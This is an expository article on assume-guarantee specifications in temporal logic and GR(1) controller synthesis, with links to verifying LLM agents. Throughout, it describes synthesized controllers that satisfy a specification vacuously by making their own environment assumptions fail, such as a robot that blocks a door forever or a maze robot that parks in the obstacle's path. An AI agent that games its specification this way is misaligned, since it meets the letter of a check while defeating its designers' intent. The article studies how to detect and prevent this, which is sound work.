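# Vacuous satisfaction and environment assumptions in specifications of reactive agents

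## What an assume-guarantee specification says and how it can be met trivially

An assume-guarantee specification requires a system that runs without end to behave in a certain way, provided its environment behaves in a certain way. Engineers write such specifications for circuits, communication protocols and robot controllers, and more recently for software agents built on language models. They need the condition because few useful promises hold in every circumstance. A robot, for example, cannot fetch anything from a room whose door never opens. But an "if … then" statement is also true whenever its "if" part is false, in which case logicians call it vacuously true. A controller can therefore provably satisfy its specification without doing anything its designers wanted.

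### Traces and temporal logic

A reactive agent, also called a controller here, keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with its environment, which is everything outside it, including other machines, people and doors. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, contrasts reactive systems with programs that read some input, compute, and end with an output. Because a reactive agent has no final result, we have to judge it by its whole history. We divide time into steps and record at each step which of a fixed list of basic facts are true, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is in room A". The resulting infinite sequence is a trace. A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

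Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for defining such sets. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reactive systems in 1977, and according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, temporal logic is now also the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents built on language models. Its formulas combine basic facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with a handful of operators on time. At a given step of a trace these have the following meanings:

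- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never come, in which case p must stay true for ever.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Most useful formulas nest the operators. G(request → F grant) means that every request is eventually granted. GF p means that at every step, p is true then or later, so p is true infinitely often. FG p is stronger and means that p is true at every step from some point on.

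Computer scientists distinguish safety properties ("something bad never happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions now in general use. If a trace violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "The robot never drives through a closed door" is a safety property. "The door is open infinitely often" is a liveness property, since a door that has stayed shut for a million steps may still open infinitely often afterwards. Many properties are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, the formula p U q splits into "p never fails before q holds"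 and "q eventually holds".

An observer can detect a safety violation when it happens, but can never do this for a liveness violation, because the required event may still occur later. For example, if a door must eventually open, watching it stay closed all day doesn't show that the requirement has been violated.

### Checking a system and computing one

An engineer can use a formula for model checking or for synthesis. In model checking, the engineer already has a system, or a model of one, and a program determines whether all its traces satisfy the formula. In synthesis, the engineer supplies only the formula, and a program computes a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists.

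Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, then the system chooses the outputs, and play continues forever. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A strategy for the system is a rule that determines the next output from the inputs so far, and it is winning if the trace satisfies the formula whatever inputs the environment chooses. A winning strategy is a controller, and a formula that has one is called realizable.

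Realizability is a much stronger demand than satisfiability, which requires only a single trace on which the formula is true. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) point out in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that satisfiability is enough for a closed system, which has no outside inputs, but an open system has to cope with whatever inputs arrive. If the agent has no winning strategy for making a formula true, the environment has one for making it false. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) derive this from a theorem that Martin proved in 1975.

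Synthesis also takes far more computation than model checking. Model checking an LTL formula needs memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, while the worst-case time for synthesis grows doubly exponentially. Practical synthesis tools therefore mostly accept restricted forms such as GR(1), in which assumptions and guarantees consist of initial conditions, step-by-step rules and "infinitely often" goals.

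A synthesis program uses only the formula, and any controller that satisfies it is equally acceptable. Finkbeiner gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a bus between two clients. It must never grant the bus to both at once, and it must eventually answer every request. A circuit that ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn, forever, meets both requirements and is simpler than one that keeps track of requests. This arbiter is correct, and it is harmless because both clients still get what they need. Conditional specifications also allow solutions that do more harm.

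### The robot and the door

The conditional form is

assumption → guarantee

where both sides are temporal formulas and the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, applied to whole traces. Misra and Chandy introduced specifications of this shape in 1981. They are still the standard input to robot synthesis: Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, generate high-level robot supervisors from exactly such an implication.

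A small example shows how it works. Two rooms, A and B, have one door between them. Directly in front of the door, on A's side, is a spot S that belongs to neither room. At the start the robot stands at S and the door is closed. At each step the environment sets the door, open or closed, and then the robot moves. It may stay put or pass between S and room A. It may also cross to the other side of the door, but only when the door is open. One physical rule limits the environment: a closed door cannot open while the robot stands at S, much as an automatic door will not swing into an obstacle. In LTL the rule is

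G((robot at S ∧ door closed) → X door closed).

Neither side can break these rules. The specification adds an assumption that the door is open infinitely often (GF open) and a guarantee that the robot visits rooms A and B infinitely often each. The example simplifies one from *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026), in which a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room of an apartment provided that every door keeps opening.

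Without the assumption, the guarantee would be satisfiable but not realizable, because the environment could leave the door shut. With the assumption, the robot has a winning strategy, which we call the honest strategy. It steps back from S into room A and waits. When the door opens, it crosses to B, waits for the door to be open again, crosses back, and repeats this. After the first step it never stands at S, so nothing it does keeps the door closed. If the door is open infinitely often, every wait ends, and the robot visits both rooms infinitely often. One trace of this strategy begins: door closed, robot at S; closed, A; closed, A; open, B; closed, B; open, A.

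A simpler winning strategy is to stand at S forever. The door starts closed and, because the robot is always at S, it stays closed at every later step. GF open is therefore false and the implication is true, even though the robot never visits either room. This blocking strategy wins against every environment, as the honest one does. The assumption is still a liveness property, because any finite record of a closed door has continuations in which the door opens, but the robot's strategy rules them all out.

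The door has to be closed when the robot takes its position at S. If it were open, the environment could leave it open, the assumption would hold, and the robot would lose.

The implication has four cases.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Specification | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | satisfied | The door keeps opening and the robot keeps crossing |
| holds | fails | violated | The door keeps opening and the robot never leaves room A |
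| fails | holds | satisfied | Cannot occur: without the door the robot cannot keep changing rooms |
| fails | fails | satisfied | The robot stands at S for ever and the door stays shut |

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) presents the same table as a matrix of payoffs, with 0 when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and 1 in every other case. Optimizing for those payoffs does not favor the honest robot over the blocking one. Bloem and colleagues accept that the implication captures correctness, but they argue that correctness is a very incomplete notion of what makes a system desirable.

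### Four routes to empty satisfaction

A specification can come out true for nothing in several ways, and they differ in where the trouble starts.

A specification can be met trivially because its assumption contradicts itself. For example, one engineer might write "the door is open infinitely often" and a colleague might add "from some point on the door stays closed". No trace satisfies both clauses, so the implication is true of every trace and every controller passes, including one that is switched off. Aminof and colleagues make the same point about strategies: if no environment strategy fits the assumption, every agent strategy achieves every goal. To avoid what he calls the "false implies everything" problem, Wiltsche (2018) recommends in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* proving that the assumptions are satisfiable. This test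 should be done on the assumption alone, before it is used. It can be computationally hard in the worst case (it is NP-complete even for the restricted formulas that his synthesis tool accepts), but it requires only the text of the assumption, not the physical system.

A specification can also be met trivially when its assumption holds, if the guarantee contains a condition that never occurs. Suppose the robot's guarantee is that whenever someone calls it from room B, it eventually goes there, written G(call → F robot in B). If nobody ever calls, every robot satisfies this. Alpern and Schneider note in passing that a property of the form "every event of one type leads to an event of another" holds on an execution in which neither event happens. A trigger such as the call is easy to confuse with an assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) distinguishes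 the two with the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption about the environment is that the policy service supplies valid authorization data. The guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorized limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger, which creates an obligation during the run.

If nobody requests a refund one afternoon, a requirement about refund requests holds trivially, and nothing is wrong. It is more serious if the triggering situation never arises in any run, for example because nobody connected the call button in the model. A model checker then correctly reports that the requirement holds on every trace, even though the check never tested how the system responds to the trigger.

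The blocking robot takes a different route: the agent itself makes the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues compare it to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that none of the players gets injured, and who injures one himself in the last few minutes. They also give a formal version with requests r and grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

One example specification assumes that the environment sends infinitely many requests but never sends another before the last one is granted. If this assumption holds, the system must grant every request at the next step. A system that grants nothing meets this specification. After the first request, the environment either sends another before the first is granted, which violates the assumption, or sends no more, in which case there are not infinitely many requests. The assumption fails either way, so the system is not required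 to grant anything.

Real tools return such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells in which a robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle shares the maze, and the assumption treats it as a second robot that visits the other two corners infinitely often. Walls force both through the middle cells. The robot could wait for the obstacle to clear the passage and then go through. Instead, the GR(1) synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which, once the obstacle has moved to the upper half of the maze, the robot drives to the lower left corner, which the obstacle needs to visit, and stays there for ever. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies,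 which they describe as satisfying the letter of the specification but not its intent.

One response is to disallow assumptions that an agent could defeat. Aminof and colleagues count a formula as an environment assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does, and Chatterjee and colleagues require the same of the assumptions they compute. By that standard, "the door is open infinitely often" is not a legitimate assumption in the robot example, because a robot at S can prevent it.

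Finally, the environment can break the assumption on its own. If the honest robot waits in room A and the door jams, the specification is satisfied although the robot never reaches B, and the robot could not have done better. In other cases the agent could still do something useful. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 101 arrive, the implication is true whatever happens next, so a synthesized controller may stop serving all of them, even though it could have made only one plane wait. A controller may also halt. Wiltsche notes that the finite-state machines he synthesizes can have no transition for an input that the assumptions exclude. The machine blocks when such an input arrives, and the specification still holds.

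The robot behind the jammed door and the robot that blocks the door fall in the same row of the implication's truth table. They differ in whether the door could have opened if the environment had acted differently, and we can't determine this from the implication's truth value on a single trace.

Researchers disagree about which of these routes are faults and what is at fault. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert treat possible blocking as a quality issue in the specification. Majumdar and colleagues instead change what the synthesis algorithm must deliver, and Bloem and colleagues would still require the flight controller to do its job after the 101st plane.

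## The standard view: the agent owes its guarantee only if the assumption holds

The oldest and most widely used reading treats an assume-guarantee specification as a plain implication from the assumption to the guarantee. If the assumption fails, the agent owes nothing, even if the agent itself caused the failure. Critics find this too generous to the agent, but there are good arguments for it. Most useful specifications are unrealizable without assumptions, and conditional guarantees let engineers verify the parts of a large system separately.

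Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, uses an arbiter that lends one resource to several clients to show why assumptions are necessary. A client raises a request signal, the arbiter raises the matching grant signal, the client lowers its request when it has finished, and the arbiter then lowers the grant. Neither side may skip a stage. The arbiter must never grant the resource to two clients at once, and each client's request and grant signals must agree infinitely often, so that no request stays open forever. This specification is unrealizable because the protocol gives the arbiter no way to take the resource back from a client that never lowers its request, and the other clients are left waiting. Pnueli then adds the assumption that, for each client, there are infinitely many steps at which it is not both requesting and holding the resource. With this assumption,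 the specification is realizable, and the synthesis program returns a working arbiter.

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows the same need in an industrial design, the arbiter for a standard on-chip bus from the chip designer ARM. The specification has eleven guarantees and four assumptions. One assumption is that the device receiving data signals infinitely often that it is ready. A device that never did so would lock the bus, and no arbiter could then serve any device. ARM's standard already forbids such devices, so the assumption only records what the makers of the other components have agreed to.

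The standard view also avoids blaming an agent for failures that its environment causes. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a queue that receives values on one channel and sends them on another, using a handshake with its neighbors. An engineer could require the queue to work correctly even if a neighbor breaks the handshake, but such a queue might be impossible to build. When an input to real hardware changes at a forbidden moment, the circuit can enter a metastable state and produce unpredictable outputs. Abadi and Lamport conclude that a specification should allow bad behavior by the queue when the environment's misbehavior causes it. More recently, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) starts from the observation that guarantees for synthesized controllers depend in practice on assumptions about how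 the controller and environment interact.

### Components that rely on each other

In 1983 Cliff Jones developed a proof method, now called rely-guarantee reasoning, that uses conditional promises to verify programs whose threads share memory. Each thread has a rely condition, which limits what the other threads may do to the shared variables, and a guarantee condition, which limits what the thread itself may do to them. The verifier proves each thread correct under its rely condition, then checks that the other threads' guarantees imply that rely condition.

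Abadi and Lamport give an example with two processes that compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Suppose a programmer rewrites the first process so that it copies b into a private variable before comparing and subtracting. On its own, the new version is incorrect, because b might change after the copy and the process would subtract an outdated value. It is correct if b doesn't change while a is larger than b. The other process satisfies this assumption, since it changes b only when b is larger. The programmer can therefore check the new code under this one assumption, without considering every way the two processes' steps might interleave.

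The obvious proof rule has two conditions. Each rewritten process must meet its specification if its assumption holds, and the specifications together must imply the assumptions. Abadi and Lamport warn that this rule is unsound. If every assumption and every specification is "false", both conditions hold trivially, and we could use the rule to prove that the system satisfies "false". Their theorem needs more complicated conditions.

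The difficulty is that the reasoning is circular, because each process depends on the other's good behavior. To isolate it, Abadi and Lamport take two processes that do nothing but copy. One controls a variable c and keeps setting it to d, and the other controls d and keeps setting it to c. Both variables start at 0. Now consider two pairs of promises:

- The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse.
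- The first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually equals 1, and the second guarantees the reverse.

The copying processes satisfy all four promises. In the "always 0" case, the circular argument gives the right answer, since both variables stay at 0. In the "eventually 1" case, it gives the wrong answer, since each process waits for the other to set its variable to 1 first and neither ever does.

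"Always 0" is a safety property, so a violation happens at a definite step. One of the processes would have to break its guarantee first, while its own assumption still held, and so would violate its specification. A failure to reach 1 happens at no particular step, so no process fails first. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

Even for safety properties, the argument works only if the promise has the right form. Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. The plain implication is too weak, because if both processes set their variables to 7 at the first step, both assumptions are false and both implications are true. Requiring a guarantee to last only as long as its assumption is also too weak, because both guarantees, and therefore both assumptions, could fail at the same step. With the extra step, induction shows that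 both guarantees always hold. At the first step no assumption has failed yet, so both guarantees must hold. If both guarantees have held up to step n, so have both assumptions, because each assumption is the other process's guarantee. Both guarantees must therefore hold at step n + 1.

Wiltsche encountered the same circularity with rescue robots that communicate by a protocol. Each robot must follow its part of the protocol only if its partner does. A naive formalization of this rule would allow the robots to do anything if none of them followed its part at the start.

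*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) still used the plain form, "E implies M", where E is the assumption about the environment and M the guarantee. This form permits a trace on which the system breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks its assumption. In a later comment on the paper, Lamport defended the choice by arguing that these are "behaviors that no correct implementation could allow". A system that breaks its guarantee while the assumption still holds can't foresee whether the environment will later break the assumption, and if it doesn't, the implication is false. Abadi and Lamport later preferred the "one step longer" form because it simplified and strengthened their results. The defense of the plain form is sound as long as the system can't influence whether the assumption holds. If the system can make the assumption fail, it can break its guarantee first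 and still satisfy the implication.

Circular liveness guarantees remain difficult to handle. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* gives an algorithm for constructing assumptions that let several agents cooperate. It also proves that for some games "infinitely often" assumptions about states are not enough, because the agents' liveness goals depend on each other in a circle. Lamport also came to doubt how often it helps to split a proof by components, and titled a paper on the subject "Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder".

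### The GR(1) format

In synthesis the standard view took its most practical form in GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the same three parts on both sides of the implication. The robot-and-door example already fits the format:

| Part | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | The door is closed | The robot is at S |
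| Step-by-step rules | A closed door stays closed while the robot is at S | The robot stays put, moves between S and A, or crosses an open door |
| "Infinitely often" goals | The door is open | The robot is in A; the robot is in B |

Because the environment moves first in each step, its rules can refer to the present state and to the next inputs, but not to the next outputs, which the system hasn't chosen yet. The system's rules can refer to all of these. If the assumption has goals a₁, …, aₘ and the guarantee has goals g₁, …, gₙ, the system must make the following formula true while both sides keep to their rules:

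(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

The GR(1) format can also express some requirements that do not have the form GF g. For "every request is eventually granted", we can add a variable that records whether a request is pending and require that infinitely often none is. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), notes that the format covers most of the well-known patterns engineers use to write LTL requirements. But a GR(1) specification contains only one implication between "infinitely often" conditions, so it cannot express requirements that need several independent ones.

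In return, engineers get faster synthesis. General LTL synthesis first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes the automaton deterministic, which can add a second exponential increase in size. GR(1) synthesis needs neither step because the rules already describe the game. The game's states are the possible combinations of variable values, and the rules determine the moves. Synthesis only has to find the states from which the system can win. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues do this in a number of steps proportional to m · n · N², where N is the number of states and each step processes a whole set of states at once. N still grows exponentially with the number of variables (twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states), but the growth is singly rather than doubly exponential.

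This made synthesis feasible for the bus arbiter, but the time needed grew quickly with the number of devices competing for the bus. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues synthesized an arbiter for two devices in a few seconds, but ten devices took about an hour and a half and twelve took 21 hours. The synthesized circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one.

### How the algorithm finds the winning states

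The algorithm depends on one operation, the controllable predecessor, written Cpre. For a set of states Z, Cpre Z contains every state from which the system can force the next state to be in Z, meaning that for every next input the environment's rules allow, the system's rules allow some output that leads into Z.

The algorithm applies this operation again and again until nothing changes. It does so in two ways. A least fixed point, written μ, starts from the empty set and grows, and is suited to "the system can reach this in finitely many steps". A greatest fixed point, written ν, starts from all states and shrinks, and is suited to "the system can keep this up for ever". In the form that *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes, with all the goals under one outer fixed point, the set of winning states is

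νZ ⋀ⱼ μY ⋁ᵢ νX [(gⱼ ∧ Cpre Z) ∨ Cpre Y ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Cpre X)].

The bracket lists three ways in which a state can be good for the system while it pursues goal gⱼ:

- gⱼ ∧ Cpre Z: the goal is true now, and the system can move to a state from which it can still win and so pursue the next goal.
- Cpre Y: the system can force a move to a state that is closer to the goal. Because Y is a least fixed point, this can happen only finitely often before the goal is reached.
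- ¬aᵢ ∧ Cpre X: assumption goal aᵢ is false now, and the system can force the next state to be in X. Because X is a greatest fixed point, the system may use this option for ever.

The conjunction over j makes every goal attainable from every winning state, and the disjunction over i lets the system choose which assumption goal to wait on. The three nested loops have hardly changed since. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) builds on them as the classical algorithm.

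The door example has six states, one for each combination of the door (open or closed) and the robot's position (S, A or B). The only assumption goal is "the door is open". For the goal "the robot is in B", Z starts as the set of all six states and Y as the empty set, so the second option is unavailable in the first round. The table shows how each state enters the set.

| State | Enters in | Reason |
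|---|---|---|
| Robot in B, door open or closed | Round 1 | The goal is true |
| Robot in A, door closed | Round 1 | If the door stays closed, the robot waits; if it opens, the robot crosses to B |
| Robot at S, door closed | Round 1 | The door must stay closed, and the robot can stay at S |
| Robot in A or at S, door open | Round 2 | If the door closes, the robot goes to or stays in A; if it is open, the robot crosses to B |

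All six states are in the set after two rounds. The computation for the goal "the robot is in A" also ends with all six, so Z never shrinks and the algorithm stops. Every state is winning, including the initial one, so the specification is realizable.

Two of these states enter through the third option, and they show both why the formula needs that option and what is wrong with it. In room A with the door closed, the robot can only wait. The environment can open the door at any step, and if it never does, the assumption fails without the robot causing it. Without the third option, the algorithm would reject the honest strategy. At S with the door closed, the robot can also stay where it is forever, but there its own position keeps the door shut. The formula treats the two cases alike because it tests only whether the system can stay in states where the assumption goal is false, not whether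 the environment can get out of them.

The final step turns the winning states into a controller. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues build it from three kinds of moves, which correspond to the three options: switch to the next goal when the present one is true, get closer to the present goal, or stay in a set X while an assumption goal is false. At the start, when the robot is at S and the door is closed, only the last kind applies. The robot may step back to A or remain at S, because both moves keep it in X. To build a circuit, the program must fix one output for each situation, and the published method uses the remaining freedom to keep the circuit small. So whether we get the honest robot or the blocking one can depend on which is easier to encode.

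### Plain and strict implication

The GR(1) game is not quite the same as the implication from assumption to guarantee. In the plain reading, we gather all parts of each side:

(initₑ ∧ G rulesₑ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF aᵢ) → (initₛ ∧ G rulesₛ ∧ ⋀ⱼ GF gⱼ),

where e stands for the environment and s for the system. Under this formula a system may break one of its own step-by-step rules, provided that some part of the assumption fails sooner or later. In the game, a system that has no legal move loses on the spot. The game therefore corresponds to a stronger formula, called strict implication:

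(initₑ → initₛ) ∧ (initₑ → G(H rulesₑ → rulesₛ)) ∧ ((initₑ ∧ G rulesₑ) → (⋀ᵢ GF aᵢ → ⋀ⱼ GF gⱼ)).

H p means that p is true now and was true at every earlier step. The system must start correctly if the environment does, must keep its rules as long as the environment has kept its own, and must meet its "infinitely often" goals if the environment always keeps its rules and meets its own goals. The second requirement resembles Abadi and Lamport's condition but is slightly weaker, because the system no longer has to keep its rules from the step at which the environment first breaks one. The system moves second in each step, so it has already seen the violation.

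Every controller that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the plain one, but a small example from Roveri and others shows that the converse is false. The environment controls a signal x and the system a signal y. The environment must keep x on and must make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and must turn y off infinitely often. If the environment keeps x on, the system's two requirements contradict each other. The plain implication is still realizable, because the system can set y to the opposite of x at every step. This violates the system's own requirement, but x and y are never equal, so the assumption fails. Under the strict formula the specification is unrealizable, because the system must keep y equal to x as long as the environment keeps x on.

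Oded Maler contributed an even simpler case. The environment must increase a number at every step, but the number can't go above 10. The system must do the same with a number that can't go above 5, so both must eventually fail. The plain implication is realizable because the environment eventually violates the assumption, but the strict formula is unrealizable because the system fails first. Swapping the limits makes both formulas realizable.

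Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from such cases. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues think the strict reading matches what we want from a system, and that if a system can succeed only by violating its own safety rules, the designer should be told. Klein (2011), in *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling*, takes the plain implication as the intended meaning, so he considers the GR(1) algorithm wrong when it rejects specifications that some controller satisfies. Klein, whose chapter comes from joint work with Pnueli, fixes this by converting the system's safety rules into an additional liveness goal, which requires only slightly more computation. He also proves that the two formulas have exactly the same controllers whenever the environment is well-separated, which means roughly that no system can force it to violate its assumptions. The plain reading therefore helps a system only if the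 system can make the assumption fail. This is a good reason to prefer the strict reading, since hardly any designer would want the controllers it excludes.

Strict implication doesn't exclude all of them, as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show with two versions of their request-and-grant example. In the original version, the system owes a grant one step after every request, and under the plain reading it can win by never granting anything. Under the strict reading, that strategy loses. If the environment sends one request and is silent at the next step, it has broken no rule so far, but the system has failed to give the grant it owed at that step. The system loses because it broke a safety guarantee first.

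The second version only changes "at the next step" to "eventually":

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g).

The environment again sends one request and the system never answers. The system has not broken its guarantee at any step, because the grant could still come later. The environment must still either repeat its request too early or stop sending requests. Either way the assumption fails, so the system also wins under the strict reading.

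Strict implication has the same limit that Abadi and Lamport found with the copying processes. It depends on whether the assumption or the guarantee fails first, and a liveness guarantee never fails at any particular step. Strict implication therefore doesn't rule out the robot that blocks the door, since that robot obeys every rule of movement and its guarantees to visit A and B are both liveness properties.

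### Four goals, and the case for blaming the specification

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system:

- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no strategy fulfils the guarantees against every environment, try to fulfil them when the environment permits it.
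- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

The plain implication expresses only correctness, so it meets that goal by definition but places no limit on laziness. Suppose a system must grant two kinds of request, though never both at once, and may assume that the two never arrive together. If they do arrive together even once, the system may ignore all requests from then on. It would be more sensible to drop one of the two and carry on. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out that a synthesis program that minimizes circuit size might well produce a system that ignores the requests.

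The standard approach also produces no strategy when success can't be guaranteed. If a specification is unrealizable, the program reports only that it is unrealizable. One example is the goal GF(o ∧ X i), where the system controls o and the environment controls i. The goal requires that, infinitely often, o is on and i is on one step later. The system can't enforce this, but it might succeed if it turns o on as often as possible, whereas it will certainly fail if it leaves o off. Synthesis that considers only the worst case doesn't favor either strategy.

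A system can satisfy the implication by actively making the assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues grant that this can be acceptable if the environment really is an adversary. But in a modular design, the "environment" of one component is the rest of the system, and a component that makes its neighbors fail breaks the product it belongs to. To illustrate the difference, they assign a cooperative system a payoff of 1 if assumption and guarantee both hold, 0.75 if only the guarantee holds, 0.25 if only the assumption holds, and 0 if neither does. Only the order of these payoffs matters. The robot that blocks the door comes last, below a robot that sits idly in room A while the door keeps opening. Under the plain implication, the blocking robot gets the full payoff and the idle one gets none.

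Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues judge that strict implication partly meets the goal of cooperation but fails the goals about laziness and giving up. They conclude that none of the eleven approaches they compare meets all four goals.

Defenders of the standard view answer that the fault lies in what the engineer wrote. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues call a specification "not well structured" if the system can benefit from the link between its own safety rules and the environment's liveness. Their experience with the bus arbiter gives this some support. Mistakes in the specification showed up at once, because either it became unrealizable or the synthesized system behaved nonsensically, though finding the cause was much harder. The text was also short and readable enough that staff at ARM's help desk quickly found errors in a draft. If people can read and correct a specification that easily,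 it may be better to repair it than to change the meaning of "if … then" for everyone.

The door example shows how such a repair might go. The assumption "the door is open infinitely often" is a poor description of this door, which can't open while the robot stands in front of it. A more accurate one is that infinitely often the door is open or the robot is at S:

GF(open ∨ robot at S).

A robot that stays at S forever now makes the assumption true, so it must visit A and B, and it loses because it doesn't. The honest robot leaves S after the first step, and from then on the new assumption is equivalent to the old one. All six states are still winning, but the algorithm behaves differently. At S with the door closed, the assumption goal is now true, so the third option is no longer available. This state enters the set only in the second round, through Cpre Y, and the controller has to step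 back into A.

Defenders of the standard view can also appeal to rely-guarantee reasoning, in which each assumption in one component's specification must be proved about the other components. An engineer who tried to prove that the door opens infinitely often with the blocking robot in place would fail, and would discover the problem. On this reading, the implication is only half of the proof, and the robot's strategy goes undetected because nobody has tried to prove the assumption.

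This answer is good when the environment consists of other components with their own specifications. It is weaker for doors, weather and people, about which there may be nothing to prove. It also requires the engineer to notice the flaw. Under strict implication, the specification in Roveri's example is unrealizable, which exposes the contradiction. But the same algorithm reports success for the original door specification, and the engineer can find the blocking strategy only by inspecting the controller or testing separately for well-separation. Majumdar and colleagues prefer to change the algorithm, adding a fourth nested fixed point so that the system always leaves the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions.

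Rewriting the assumption also does little about laziness. The simplest way to make a system behave well when an assumption fails is to delete the assumption and synthesize again, but this rarely works because engineers usually add an assumption only when the guarantee is unrealizable without it. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues say a disadvantage of their algorithm is that the resulting system can behave arbitrarily once the environment violates its assumptions, and some of them later developed other algorithms for that case.

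## The vacuity view: a pass counts only if every part of the requirement mattered

The standard view accepts any system that makes the implication true. In the 1990s, engineers who checked hardware designs against temporal formulas found that many of the passes were worthless, because the situation a formula described never arose in the model. They kept the ordinary meaning of "if … then" but added a second test, under which a pass counts only if every part of the requirement affected the result. A pass that fails this test is called vacuous.

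### Antecedent failure and IBM's figures

Beatty and Bryant described the simplest case in 1994, in a paper on verifying a microprocessor. A requirement of the form G(p → q) holds whatever q is if its antecedent, p, is false in every state the model can reach. Beatty and Bryant called this antecedent failure. The robot whose call button nobody connected is an example, since it would also satisfy "whenever someone calls, the robot eventually shuts down".

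Three years later Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

The 20% is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware projects in the 1990s, and it applies to first runs, before anyone has debugged the formulas. Researchers have not replaced it with a better number. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, still quoted it as evidence that the problem is serious. Later measurements mostly concern how much computation the check takes. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, for example, found that their version of the check added negligibly to total running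 time. According to *Timed Vacuity*, most industrial model-checking tools now include vacuity detection.

### What it means for a part to matter

Beer and colleagues generalized antecedent failure to other temporal formulas. Let M be a model that satisfies a requirement φ, and let ψ be a subformula of φ, meaning a part of φ that is itself a formula. We write φ[ψ ← ψ′] for φ with ψ replaced by ψ′.

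- ψ does not affect φ in M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every formula ψ′.
- M satisfies φ vacuously if φ has some subformula that does not affect φ in M.

There are infinitely many possible replacements ψ′, but trying one is usually enough, and the polarity of ψ determines which. To find the polarity, we first rewrite every α → β as ¬α ∨ β. An occurrence of ψ is positive if it is under an even number of negations (including zero) and negative if it is under an odd number.

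Strengthening a positive part never weakens the whole formula. The strongest formula is "false", because it implies every other. So if M satisfies φ when "false" replaces a positive ψ, then M satisfies φ when anything else replaces ψ. For a negative ψ, the hardest replacement is "true". The argument works if ψ occurs only once in φ, or if all its occurrences have the same polarity.

For example, the requirement G(req → F grant), "a grant eventually follows every request", is equivalent to G(¬req ∨ F grant), so req occurs negatively and grant positively.

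To test grant, we replace it with false. F false is false because false holds at no step, so the formula becomes G(req → false). This is equivalent to G ¬req, which means that no request ever arrives. To test req, we replace it with true. G(true → F grant) simplifies to GF grant, which means that grants keep coming forever, whether or not anyone requests them.

Both results are stronger than the original requirement, and the model checker can test each with one more run. If the model satisfies G ¬req, the original requirement passed only because nobody made a request.

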